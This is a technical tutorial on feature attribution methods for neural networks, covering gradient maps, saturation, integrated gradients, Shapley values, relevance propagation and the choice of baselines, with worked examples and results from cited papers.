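# Nonlinear attribution methods for deep networks

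## What an attribution is and what the gradient leaves out

An attribution method gives each input feature a number for its part in a single prediction by a neural network. In an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the numbers can be shown over the image as a heat map. In a model that sets insurance premiums, the features might be entries in a credit record. Developers use attributions to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might use one to see which spots on a retinal photograph led to a diagnosis. The simplest methods compute these numbers from the gradient, which is the set of slopes of the output with respect to each feature at that input. Nonlinear attribution methods also use the network's behaviour at other inputs.

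There are many such methods, and they often disagree. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) show that nine popular methods give quite different maps for the same photograph of a bird. They regard it as an open problem which methods are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network actually does with its input. But some of the disagreement arises simply because the methods address different questions or explain different outputs.

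### The function and the output to explain

A trained network with fixed weights is a function f of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For an image, these numbers are pixel intensities. For text, they are the coordinates of the word vectors, so the user has to combine the attribution scores of a word's coordinates to get a score for the word.

An attribution explains one output number. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, S_c for each class c, and usually converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 using the softmax, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ). Either S_c or P_c can serve as f, but two maps of the same prediction are comparable only if they explain the same number. For example, a feature that only lowers the score of a rival class raises P_c but has no effect on S_c. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits. The reason it gives concerns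 a related task, generating an image typical of a class, in which an optimiser can raise P_c merely by lowering the other scores. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* also starts the attribution from the output without the softmax. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) instead takes f to be a function with values between 0 and 1, such as a probability.

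### Linear models

If f is linear, with f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, then feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ relative to an input of zero, and the contributions add up to f(x) − b. If the comparison is with another input x′, feature i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the sum is f(x) − f(x′). These contributions are hard to dispute because a given change in one feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others.

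One can still ask two questions about a linear model: which input the output is most sensitive to, and which input contributed most to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates them with a forecast of capital after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The coefficients are enough to decide where to put the next dollar, since x₂ returns almost ten times as much per dollar as x₁. But if x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the ranking reverses when we compare their contributions to the total. Of the final $115,000, x₁ accounts for $105,000 and x₂ for $10,000 (the paper prints 1,000, evidently a slip).

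Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients a local attribution, which describes how the output reacts to a tiny change in each feature. They call the products a global attribution, which describes how much of a finite change in the output each feature accounts for. "Global" here still refers to a single prediction, whereas other authors use the word for a description of a model over a whole data set. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the same distinction and recommends comparing local attributions only with local ones and global only with global. This is sound advice, because a benchmark that mixes them penalises a method for not measuring something it was not designed to measure.

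In a linear model, one multiplication turns the coefficients into shares of the output, but this doesn't work for a deep network because its slopes vary from one input to the next.

### The gradient map

The natural substitute for the coefficients is the set of derivatives at the input. Near x, a smooth function is close to its tangent,

f(z) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(zᵢ − xᵢ),

with every derivative taken at x, and the tangent is a linear model whose coefficients anyone can read. The idea predates its use on deep networks. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined the explanation of a classification as the gradient of the class probability. Simonyan and colleagues then applied the gradient to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. They took the derivative of the class logit with respect to every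 pixel, dropped the sign, and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The result is the gradient map, or saliency map. It needs only one backward pass through the network, however many pixels there are. Dropping the sign has a price, as Ancona and colleagues note: the map no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

Gradient maps carry information. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to seed a segmentation of the image, then drew a box around the segmented region. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge this gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had been trained only on class labels. However, localisation is a lenient test of an attribution. It can also penalise a faithful map, because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, a network may rely partly on an object's surroundings, and a map that shows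 this would score worse.

For some purposes, the gradient is what the user wants. Baehrens and colleagues were thinking of drug discovery, where chemists look for small changes that improve a known compound. In their model of mutagenicity (the tendency of a compound to damage DNA), they looked at the gradient for the presence of an epoxide, a chemical group that tends to make compounds mutagenic. The gradient was positive for almost all non-steroids but slightly negative for almost all steroids. Chemists had known since the 1980s that steroids are immune to this effect, but a single importance score for the whole data set would have hidden the difference by averaging over it.

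Many authors turn derivatives into shares of the output by multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature, a method called gradient times input. By the tangent formula, the sum of these products estimates how far the output would fall if every feature were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear function, even one with a constant term, because the constant cancels. It can fail completely for a deep network.

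### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one feature. Let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z), the most common nonlinearity in deep networks, equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. For x below 1 the two minus signs cancel and f(x) = x. From x = 1 onward the ReLU outputs 0 and f stays at 1. Take 0 as the reference point and x = 2 as the input. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and since there is only one feature, that feature must account for the whole rise. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient map shows 0, and gradient times input gives 2 × 0 = 0.

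The derivative at x = 2 is correct, since moving x to 2.01, or even down to 1.5, doesn't change the output. The error is using that derivative to explain the output's rise from 0 to 1, which happened entirely between x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 0.5, gradient times input gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is right. The method can also overestimate. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, it gives 6 × 3 = 18, twice the output.

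Real networks saturate too. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, an Unofficial Google Data Science blog post by the three researchers who wrote *Axiomatic Attribution*, uses as its running example a photograph that the Inception image classifier labels "fireboat" with probability 0.999961. Gradient times input, summed over all pixels, comes to 0.000046, and the map highlights pixels below a bridge that seem to have nothing to do with the boat. When the photograph is scaled up from black to full brightness, the probability levels off about a fifth of the way.

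Some of this flatness comes from the softmax. The slope of a probability P equals the slope of its log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), multiplied by P(1 − P), which is about 0.000039 for the fireboat. Dividing by this factor raises the sum to about 1.2 on the log-odds scale. The log-odds rise from a negative value at a black image, where the probability is close to 0, to about 10 at the photograph, so the tangent still misses most of the rise. The softmax also doesn't explain why the wrong pixels lit up, because the factor is the same for every pixel and only dims the whole map.

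Baehrens and colleagues noted this difficulty when they introduced the method. They describe a data set of three clusters in a horizontal row, in which the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. At the centre of the middle cluster, the class probability peaks and the gradient is zero, although horizontal position decides the class. Second derivatives recover the relevant direction there, but not whether it points left or right. Where the probability is flat over a whole region, the second derivatives are also zero, and Baehrens and colleagues concede that the gradient then gives no meaningful explanation.

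### Baselines and axioms

The saturation example makes sense only with a reference point. The baseline, x′, is the reference input that stands for the absence of the features; for images it is often a black picture, and for text a set of all-zero word vectors. The gradient has a baseline of its own, a point right next to the input, which Unofficial Google Data Science's post describes as "too close". With a baseline in place, Sundararajan and colleagues state a number of conditions, or axioms, that they want an attribution to meet:

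- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Other authors know this condition as summation to delta or, in game theory, as efficiency.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Dummy: a feature on which f does not depend at all gets zero.
- Linearity: the attribution for a weighted sum of two functions is the same weighted sum of their attributions.
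- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however much their weights and layers differ.

Gradient times input, with xᵢ − x′ᵢ in place of xᵢ, satisfies the last four. It fails sensitivity, as the saturation example shows, and also fails completeness. Completeness guarantees sensitivity for any method that gives zero to features equal to their baseline values, because when only one feature differs from its baseline, that feature must receive the whole change in output.

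Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because experiments on attributions are hard to interpret. If someone deletes the pixels with the highest scores and the output hardly changes, the map may be wrong, or the network may be behaving oddly on an altered image unlike anything in its training data. They found no experiment that could separate these explanations, and they borrowed their axioms from work in economics on dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants.

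Each axiom is weak on its own. A rule that gave every feature an equal share of f(x) − f(x′) would be complete, linear and symmetric, but useless, and only the dummy condition excludes it. The axioms also vary in appeal. Completeness is compelling when the output is a quantity that someone has to justify in full, such as a premium, but less so when the user only cares which class came first. Even together, the six axioms don't determine a unique attribution, since integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all of them and can still divide the same output differently.

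### Using the function away from the input

Here, a method accounts for the nonlinearity if it uses values or gradients of f at points other than the input. This condition concerns only the information a method uses, so meeting it does not guarantee a correct map. Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021) make a stronger claim in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, that their method can "fully account for the nonlinearity" of the network. A map with one number per feature can hardly do that because, as Ancona and colleagues observe, it has too few degrees of freedom to record how features act in combination.

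Four families of methods go beyond the tangent. Path integrals come from the cost-sharing theory of Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley (1974). Sundararajan and colleagues brought them to deep networks in 2017 as integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value, which Shapley proposed in 1953 for cooperative games, is the average effect on the output of adding a feature, taken over all orders of adding features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko were comparing predictions across all subsets of features by 2008, and in 2010 they used the Shapley value itself to explain individual predictions. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the layers by fixed sharing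 rules. This method is a borderline member because it uses information from beyond the input only at the level of single units, and Ancona and colleagues prove that one of its standard rules reduces to gradient times input when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. The fourth family, iterated changes to the input, dates to 2009, when Erhan and colleagues altered an image step by step to excite a chosen neuron. In 2021, Rosenzweig and colleagues turned the idea into an attribution method that blurs the pixels with small gradients, strengthens the others, and recomputes the gradient after every step. They note that the procedure would yield a linear map if it kept the first gradient throughout.

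## Checking whether the gradient is enough

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) reports that integrated gradients usually takes 20 to 300 backward passes, while a gradient map takes one. Before running the longer computation, a user can check how far the network departs from its tangent between the baseline and the input, which takes at most a few dozen evaluations of the network.

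### The gap, the curve and the drift

The check that takes the least compute compares the sum of gradient times input, Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the actual change in output, f(x) − f(x′). It needs only one extra forward pass, at the baseline. The gradient fails this check on the fireboat photograph, where the sum is near 0 and the change is near 1.

Plotting g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) together with its tangent at α = 1 shows where such a gap comes from. Here α = 0 is the baseline and α = 1 is the input. By the chain rule, the tangent's slope is the sum of gradient times input, so at α = 0 the tangent differs from g by exactly the gap.

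In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) drew this curve for thirty random ImageNet photographs, scaling each one up from black. The curve flattened for all thirty, and for most of them by α = 0.2. The logits flattened too. For one photograph, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with probability 0.9938, most of the pixels with large gradients lay above the camera or to its left. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the label stayed the same and the probability rose to 0.9966. They concluded that the areas were irrelevant to the classification. That reasonably explains why the probability was high, although the log-odds rose from about 5.1 to 5.7. Blacking out pixels is also a large change, whereas a gradient map describes the effect of small ones.

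Even a gap of zero and a perfectly straight curve do not guarantee that the gradient divides the output sensibly. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1),

a continuous version of an example by Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. On the way from (0, 0) to (2, 2) the output climbs steadily from 0 to 8. But the slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 3 up to the point (1, 1), and 3 and 1 after it. Gradient times input gives 6 and 2, which add up to 8 as they should. Integrated gradients give 4 and 4.

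Catching this requires comparing the gradients themselves at several points on the segment, for instance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the example it drops to 0.6. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* reports low similarity in real image classifiers between attributions from the steep part of the curve and those from the flat part. The 2020 study also found that the map for the whole segment resembled the one from the flat part more closely than the one from the steep part, so averaging along the segment doesn't fully remove the influence of saturated gradients.

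### Why networks without biases pass

Some networks pass all these checks by construction when the baseline is zero. Multiplying z by a positive number a doesn't change its sign, so ReLU(az) = a ReLU(z). A layer that only multiplies by weights behaves in the same way, since W(az) = aWz. If no layer adds a bias, the factor a passes through the whole network, and

f(ax) = a f(x) for every a > 0.

Differentiating both sides of f(ax) = a f(x) with respect to xᵢ gives a times the slope at ax on the left and a times the slope at x on the right, so the two slopes are equal. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to x, and its average on that line equals its value at x. Integrated gradients multiply this average by xᵢ, so they coincide with gradient times input. Differentiating with respect to a instead, and then setting a = 1, gives Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x), so the gap is zero.

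Hesse and colleagues prove a more general version. If f(ax) = aᵏf(x), integrated gradients equal gradient times input divided by k. This explains the factor of two in the earlier x² example, where k is 2. They also note that leaky ReLUs, average pooling, max pooling and skip connections all preserve the scaling property, so many standard image classifiers need only lose their biases. They trained three of them on ImageNet both ways:

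| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference between the two maps with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The difference here is the mean relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients. Without biases, the only remaining difference is numerical error in the integral. Removing the biases reduces accuracy only slightly, but someone who has to explain an existing model can't retrain it for the purpose. The equality also requires a baseline of zeros, after any rescaling the network applies to its inputs. In the digit images that Ancona and colleagues used, the background had the value −1, so zero was a mid-grey.

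### What breaks the scaling

A bias added at the end of a network doesn't matter, because it cancels in f(x) − f(x′). But a bias before a ReLU shifts the point at which the unit switches on, so the gradient can change partway along the segment. Sigmoids are curved throughout, so they break the property even without biases. A softmax at the output also breaks it, because a probability can't keep doubling as the input doubles. This is one reason to explain logits rather than probabilities.

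After training, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored standard deviation, so it acts like an extra bias. LayerNorm, which is standard in Transformers (the architecture behind current language models), instead divides by the standard deviation of the activations it is processing, so doubling its input leaves its output almost unchanged. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that the sum of gradient times input over the layer's inputs equals the sum over its outputs multiplied by ε/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the sum over the inputs is about 1/100,000 of the sum over the outputs. The individual input scores can still be large, but they almost cancel when added.

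Attention also prevents the attribution scores from summing to the output. An attention head outputs a weighted average of token vectors, Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, where a token is a word or part of a word and the weights pᵢ themselves depend on the tokens. Each token therefore affects the average both through its own vector and through the weights. The second effect adds a term that depends on how the attention scores vary with the token vectors. In a graph Transformer that classified handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that the summed attribution scores were almost anticorrelated with the output. When they held the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisors constant during the backward pass, the sums followed the output closely, and they attributed the remaining error to biases.

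*Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with those quantities fixed, a ReLU Transformer is a linear function of its token vectors plus bias terms. The method therefore gives a token no credit for redirecting attention. To see how much this matters, the paper measures the gradients that reach the input only through the attention scores and divisors. In a classifier of film reviews, these had an average norm of 0.0006, compared with 10.35 for the routes the method keeps. In a translation model the figures were 2.26 and 15.05, so the omission looks more serious. But these norms are also local measurements. When attention is already almost entirely on one token, the gradient through the attention scores is near zero, even if removing that token would change the output completely.

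### Letting the biases fill the gap

For a ReLU network, one can compute exactly what the biases contribute to the gap. Scale the input and every bias by a, and the output also scales by a, because W(az) + ab = a(Wz + b). The same differentiation as before, now over features and biases together, gives

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₗ bₗ ∂f/∂bₗ.

Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradients and the bias terms together the full-gradients of the network. A single backward pass yields both.

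The function f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 at (1, 1). The unit is active there, so both slopes are 1, and gradient times input gives each feature 1, for a total of 2. Full-gradients also list a separate bias term, the slope of 1 times the bias of −1, which brings the total down to the output of 1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) in effect split the −1 equally between the two features. The unit is inactive for the first half of the segment and active for the second, so each slope averages 0.5 and each feature gets 0.5. Gradient times input overstates the output by a factor of two here but ranks the features as integrated gradients do, so it is enough for a user who only needs the ranking.

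The decomposition extends to other networks if we treat whatever the tangent leaves out as an implicit bias. For a curved nonlinearity σ, the implicit bias at each unit is σ(z) − σ′(z)z. Srinivas and Fleuret found that implicit biases, such as the stored averages in batch normalisation, are often much larger than the explicit ones.

An exact decomposition can still assign zero to the input features. In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, full-gradients assign the whole output to the constant 1 in front and zero to x. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show what x contributed relative to x = 0. For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret also add up the rescaled sizes of all the terms into a single heat map, FullGrad. It did well in their pixel-deletion tests, but its scores no longer sum to the output.

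They argue that no single map could avoid this trade-off. Within a region where a ReLU network is linear, it computes w·x + b, which has n + 1 parameters for n features. A map that is constant across the region has only n numbers, too few to encode both the weights and the bias. So a map can't in general be complete and also depend only on the linear piece containing the input.

### Methods that reduce to gradient times input

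Ancona and colleagues rewrote several methods as gradient times input with a substitute for the slope of each nonlinearity. LRP-ε, a common rule for relevance propagation, uses σ(z)/z, where z is the unit's input. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, which matches the slope. LRP-ε therefore equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, provided that ε is negligible and the biases receive their share of the relevance. For a sigmoid, the ratio grows without bound as z approaches 0, and the scores become concentrated on a few features.

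DeepLIFT, a related method, compares each unit with its state at the baseline. It uses the ratio (σ(z) − σ(z̄))/(z − z̄), where z̄ is the unit's input at the baseline. If the network has no biases and σ(0) = 0, a zero baseline makes every z̄ zero, and DeepLIFT's main rule reduces to LRP-ε. Together with the result on scaling, this implies that gradient times input, LRP-ε, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all produce the same map for a ReLU network without biases when the baseline is zero, so their agreement in this case is not evidence that the map is right.

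For a linear model, occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero, gives the same scores as gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues found a trained network that behaved almost like a linear model, a shallow classifier of film reviews in which each word contributed nearly independently of its context. Gradient times input is enough for such a model, even though this one's accuracy of 87.3% matched that of a recurrent network on the same reviews.

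Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, extend the comparison to every attribution φ that is complete, linear and sensitive, by which they mean that a feature without any effect gets zero (the dummy condition). For a twice-differentiable f and any point x₀, they show that

φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R),

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature and R is what remains of f after subtracting its tangent at x₀. The proof is short. Write f as a constant, a linear part and R. Linearity lets us attribute each separately, the constant gets zero, and completeness with the dummy condition forces the linear part to receive wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Setting x₀ = x turns the first term into gradient times input.

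The identity alone doesn't make the methods similar, because the remainder can be as large as the rest. In the ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) example, integrated gradients differ from gradient times input by −0.5 per feature, when the whole output is 1. The theorem covers this function's kink only through smoothing. Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the size of the remainder by LdM/2, where d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of f, and L limits how much the attribution can change when f changes slightly. This bound grows with d, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. M also grows without limit at the kinks of a ReLU network as the smoothing gets finer. Integrated gradients have no finite L in general, because adding a ripple of tiny height to f can change its slopes greatly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that known faults of gradient times input, such as its tendency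 to pick out edges, may carry over to all these methods, but the bound supports this only for functions that are nearly linear.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look grainy, because the slopes of a deep network can vary sharply between neighbouring inputs. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Daniel Smilkov and colleagues reduce the grain by adding random noise to each of many copies of the image and averaging the copies' gradient maps. The usual noise has a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021).

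SmoothGrad averages gradients at points scattered around the input, rather than along a path to a baseline. If the user keeps the signs, the average estimates the gradient, at x, of a smoother function: the mean of f over the noisy copies. The scores are still gradients and don't add up to a change in output. In the saturation example at x = 2, with a feature that ranges from 0 to 2, only about 0.6% of the copies fall below x = 1, where the slope is 1, even at the 20% noise level. SmoothGrad therefore gives about 0.006 and misses nearly all of the rise.

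The noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining grain to this, up to 12.6% in a simple experiment. Smilkov and colleagues also average integrated gradients over noisy copies. That version does include the route from the baseline, because each averaged map does.

### Questions the gradient answers best

The gradient is the right tool for finding out how to change an input slightly to get a different output. Ancona and colleagues give the example of adversarial perturbations, which are tiny, deliberate changes that make a classifier fail. A chemist looking for a small improvement to a compound has the same kind of question. Gradients can provably outperform complete methods on local questions.

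The two-feature function from the start of this section shows how a complete method can mislead here. At (1.5, 1.5), integrated gradients attribute 2.5 to x₁ and 3.5 to x₂, but adding 0.1 to x₁ raises the output by 0.3, while adding 0.1 to x₂ raises it by only 0.1. The gradient, (3, 1), predicts both changes correctly, but it may be wrong for larger ones. If x₁ falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the gradient predicts that the output will drop from 6 to 3, but it drops only to 4 because the slope changes at x₁ = 1. Plotting f along the intended change, rather than along the segment from the baseline, would reveal this change in slope.

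## Choosing what an absent feature looks like

A trained network needs a number in every input slot, so it can't run with a feature missing. A method that explains a finite change in output has to put another value in the feature's place. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with how we blame a cause by having in mind what would have happened without it. Path integrals and DeepLIFT compare the input with a baseline, and Shapley values use one to fill in the features outside a coalition (the subset of features that keep their actual values). *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) points out that the basic rule of relevance propagation amounts to a baseline of zero, although the method seems not to use one. The iterated method of Rosenzweig and colleagues uses blurred pixels as its baseline.

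In the one-feature saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the feature's score depends heavily on the baseline x′. Any complete method must give the feature a score of f(x) − f(x′), which at x = 2 is 1 with a baseline of 0 but 0 with a baseline of 1.5. Both scores are correct, but they measure different comparisons. If x were the dose of a drug, the first would compare the patient with someone who took none, and the second with someone who took slightly less. Even so, *GANMEX*, which proposes generating baselines with a neural network, observes that researchers typically treat the baseline as an afterthought.

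### Features that match the baseline

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits each integrated-gradients score into two factors, the delta xᵢ − x′ᵢ between the feature's value and its baseline, and the gradients accumulated along the line from baseline to input. If the feature equals its baseline value, the delta is zero and so is the score, however large the gradients are. Shapley values with a fixed baseline also give such a feature a score of zero, because replacing a value with an identical one doesn't change the model's output.

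A black baseline leaves black pixels out of the attribution map. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph labelled "killer whale", where the map omits the black parts of the whale. In the paper's more worrying medical example, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient arrives with a level of 0. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets a score of 0, although such a level would be fatal.

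A baseline defines what absence looks like, so if the baseline is black, a black pixel counts as already absent, even when it is part of a black object. A baseline could avoid matching the input anywhere if each pixel were set as far from its actual value as the valid range allows. But as Sturmfels and colleagues note, such an image still contains a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent absence either.

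### Zero and black

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output itself. The baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, but using that photograph as the baseline would leave traces of the alteration in the map. For an object classifier, a black image and random noise both meet the two conditions, though Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that black may give cleaner edges. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that uniform noise is unlike any image the network has seen and is no more meaningful than zero.

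Zero and black are the same thing only under some encodings, and Kindermans and colleagues built a test on this. Their first network classified handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, they added a constant m = −1 to every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0, and changed each first-layer bias from b to b − w·m. The two changes cancel:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

Both networks therefore have the same activations, outputs and gradients for corresponding images, and both reached 98.3% accuracy. Their gradient maps were identical, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps for the two networks. Both methods assign zero attribution to pixels with a value of zero, which are the black background in the first network and the fully white strokes in the second. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks when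 the baseline was the darkest value in each network's data.

Kindermans and colleagues then made that baseline fail too by adding a checkerboard instead of a constant. They also used a hand-drawn cat as a desired map s. For an image x, adding the shift m = s/∇f(x) − x makes gradient times input equal s exactly. They clipped m to ±0.3 to keep the digit visible, and the cat still appeared in the maps for gradient times input and for integrated gradients with both baselines.

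Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method must also satisfy input invariance, meaning that the map doesn't change when the input is shifted and the network cancels the shift. These failures occur because the baseline wasn't shifted with the input. If the user adds the shift m to the baseline x′ as well as to the input x, then (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, the slopes along the line are the same, and integrated gradients give the same map for any shift, including one shaped like a cat. So the user should choose the baseline in the original units and then apply the same preprocessing to it as to the input, which requires knowing what that preprocessing is. Kindermans and colleagues add that a person would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but might not notice a similar manipulation in an audio or language model.

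### Mean and blur

The mean of the data set is a sensible baseline when zero would be an extreme value, as with blood sugar. It compares a patient with an average one. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature means μᵢ, it gives feature i a score of βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Using each record as a baseline and averaging the scores gives the same result, but in a nonlinear model the two methods can give different scores. The mean may also be an input that never occurs, such as a fractional value for whether a patient is pregnant, or the grey blur produced by averaging thousands of photographs.

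A blurred copy of the image is a natural baseline because it removes detail but keeps the rough colours. It also avoids the problem with a single-colour baseline, where the map can't highlight pixels of that colour. However, a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred, so its delta is small. The map therefore favours edges and fine texture over smooth areas, regardless of which areas the network uses.

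### An example of another class

Users often want to know why the network chose one class rather than another, and an input from the other class is then the obvious baseline. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to microscope slides of tissue. Each slide is too large to process whole, so the software cuts it into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A classifier then uses these vectors to predict whether the slide contains a tumour. For a tumour slide, Vu and colleagues take the baseline from patches of tumour-free slides. They argue that the alternatives have problems as baselines, because a vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning for the classifier, the mean leans towards the more common class, and randomly drawn patches may come from the same class as the slide.

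They also change the output to be explained. If S is the vector of logits, their method computes integrated gradients of the squared distance

D(z) = ‖S(z) − S(x′)‖²,

so the scores add up to ‖S(x) − S(x′)‖². By the chain rule, each slope of S is weighted by twice the change in the logits so far. Stretches of the line where the logits are still close to their baseline values therefore count for little. Squaring also discards the direction of the change: with a single logit, a rise from 0 to 1 and a fall from 0 to −1 both give a total of 1. A high score thus marks a patch that moved the logits, which need not be evidence for a tumour.

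Vu and colleagues report more informative maps on three collections of slides: breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, kidney cancer and lung cancer. Their test starts with patches from the opposite class and replaces them with the slide's own patches, highest scores first, while recording accuracy and confidence. They use steps from 1 to 500 patches and thresholds from the top 20% to the top 99%. The test favours maps computed against their baseline because it starts from the same kind of patch. The benefit may also come largely from the baseline rather than the squared distance, since they say the baseline improves ordinary integrated gradients too.

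### Averaging over training examples

A user who doesn't want to pick one reference can average over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define expected gradients as the average of integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training data:

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)],

where x′ is a random training example and α is uniform between 0 and 1. To estimate it, one draws a pair (x′, α), computes one gradient, multiplies it by x − x′, and averages over many draws. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the training data.

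Suppose that in the saturation example half the training examples have x = 0 and half have x = 1.5. At x = 2, expected gradients give an attribution of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, whereas using the mean, 0.75, as a single baseline gives 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Expected gradients also largely avoid the problem that black pixels get no attribution when the baseline is black, because they compare each black pixel with the same pixel in other images.

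Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, where they penalise a network for attributions with unwanted properties, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. One draw per example was enough, because the errors average out over many training steps. Explaining a single prediction takes more draws. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 and found that the sum still converged more slowly than with a single baseline.

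Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures computed from synthetic data with correlated features, though most of the differences are small. When the test kept the features with the highest positive scores and replaced the rest with their means, expected gradients scored 3.731, integrated gradients 3.667 and plain gradients 0.096. Erion and colleagues report p = 0.000072 for the 17 wins, but their binomial test treats the measures as independent, and many are variants of one another. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticises expected gradients for often overestimating the importance of irrelevant background. Some overestimation is to be expected, since the background of a photograph usually differs from that of a random training image.

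### How much the baseline changes the map

Sturmfels and colleagues compared these options on Inception V4, an image classifier with over 80% accuracy on ImageNet. Changing the colour of a constant baseline moved the blind spot to the new colour. They then used each baseline to score the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with either a mean value or a blurred version, and recorded how fast the logit of the true class fell.

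Baselines drawn from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring, which suggests that a baseline has an advantage when the test defines absence in the same way. In a second test, the researchers removed a box from each image, centred on the attribution map's centre of mass. All the baselines performed similarly, and only slightly better than random scores. They suggest that this is because the objects usually lie near the middle of the picture. They name no best baseline, and they acknowledge that every method had 500 samples, although some need more to converge, and that they tried only one strength of blur.

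### Marginal and conditional removal

Expected gradients and fixed baselines replace a feature without regard to the features that remain. In a table of personal records, this can produce an eight-year-old with a mortgage. The alternative is to fill the gaps only with values that fit what is known. For a coalition S of features that keep their values x_S, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the two definitions of the output v(S):

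- Marginal (or interventional): v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the absent features come from the data independently of x_S.
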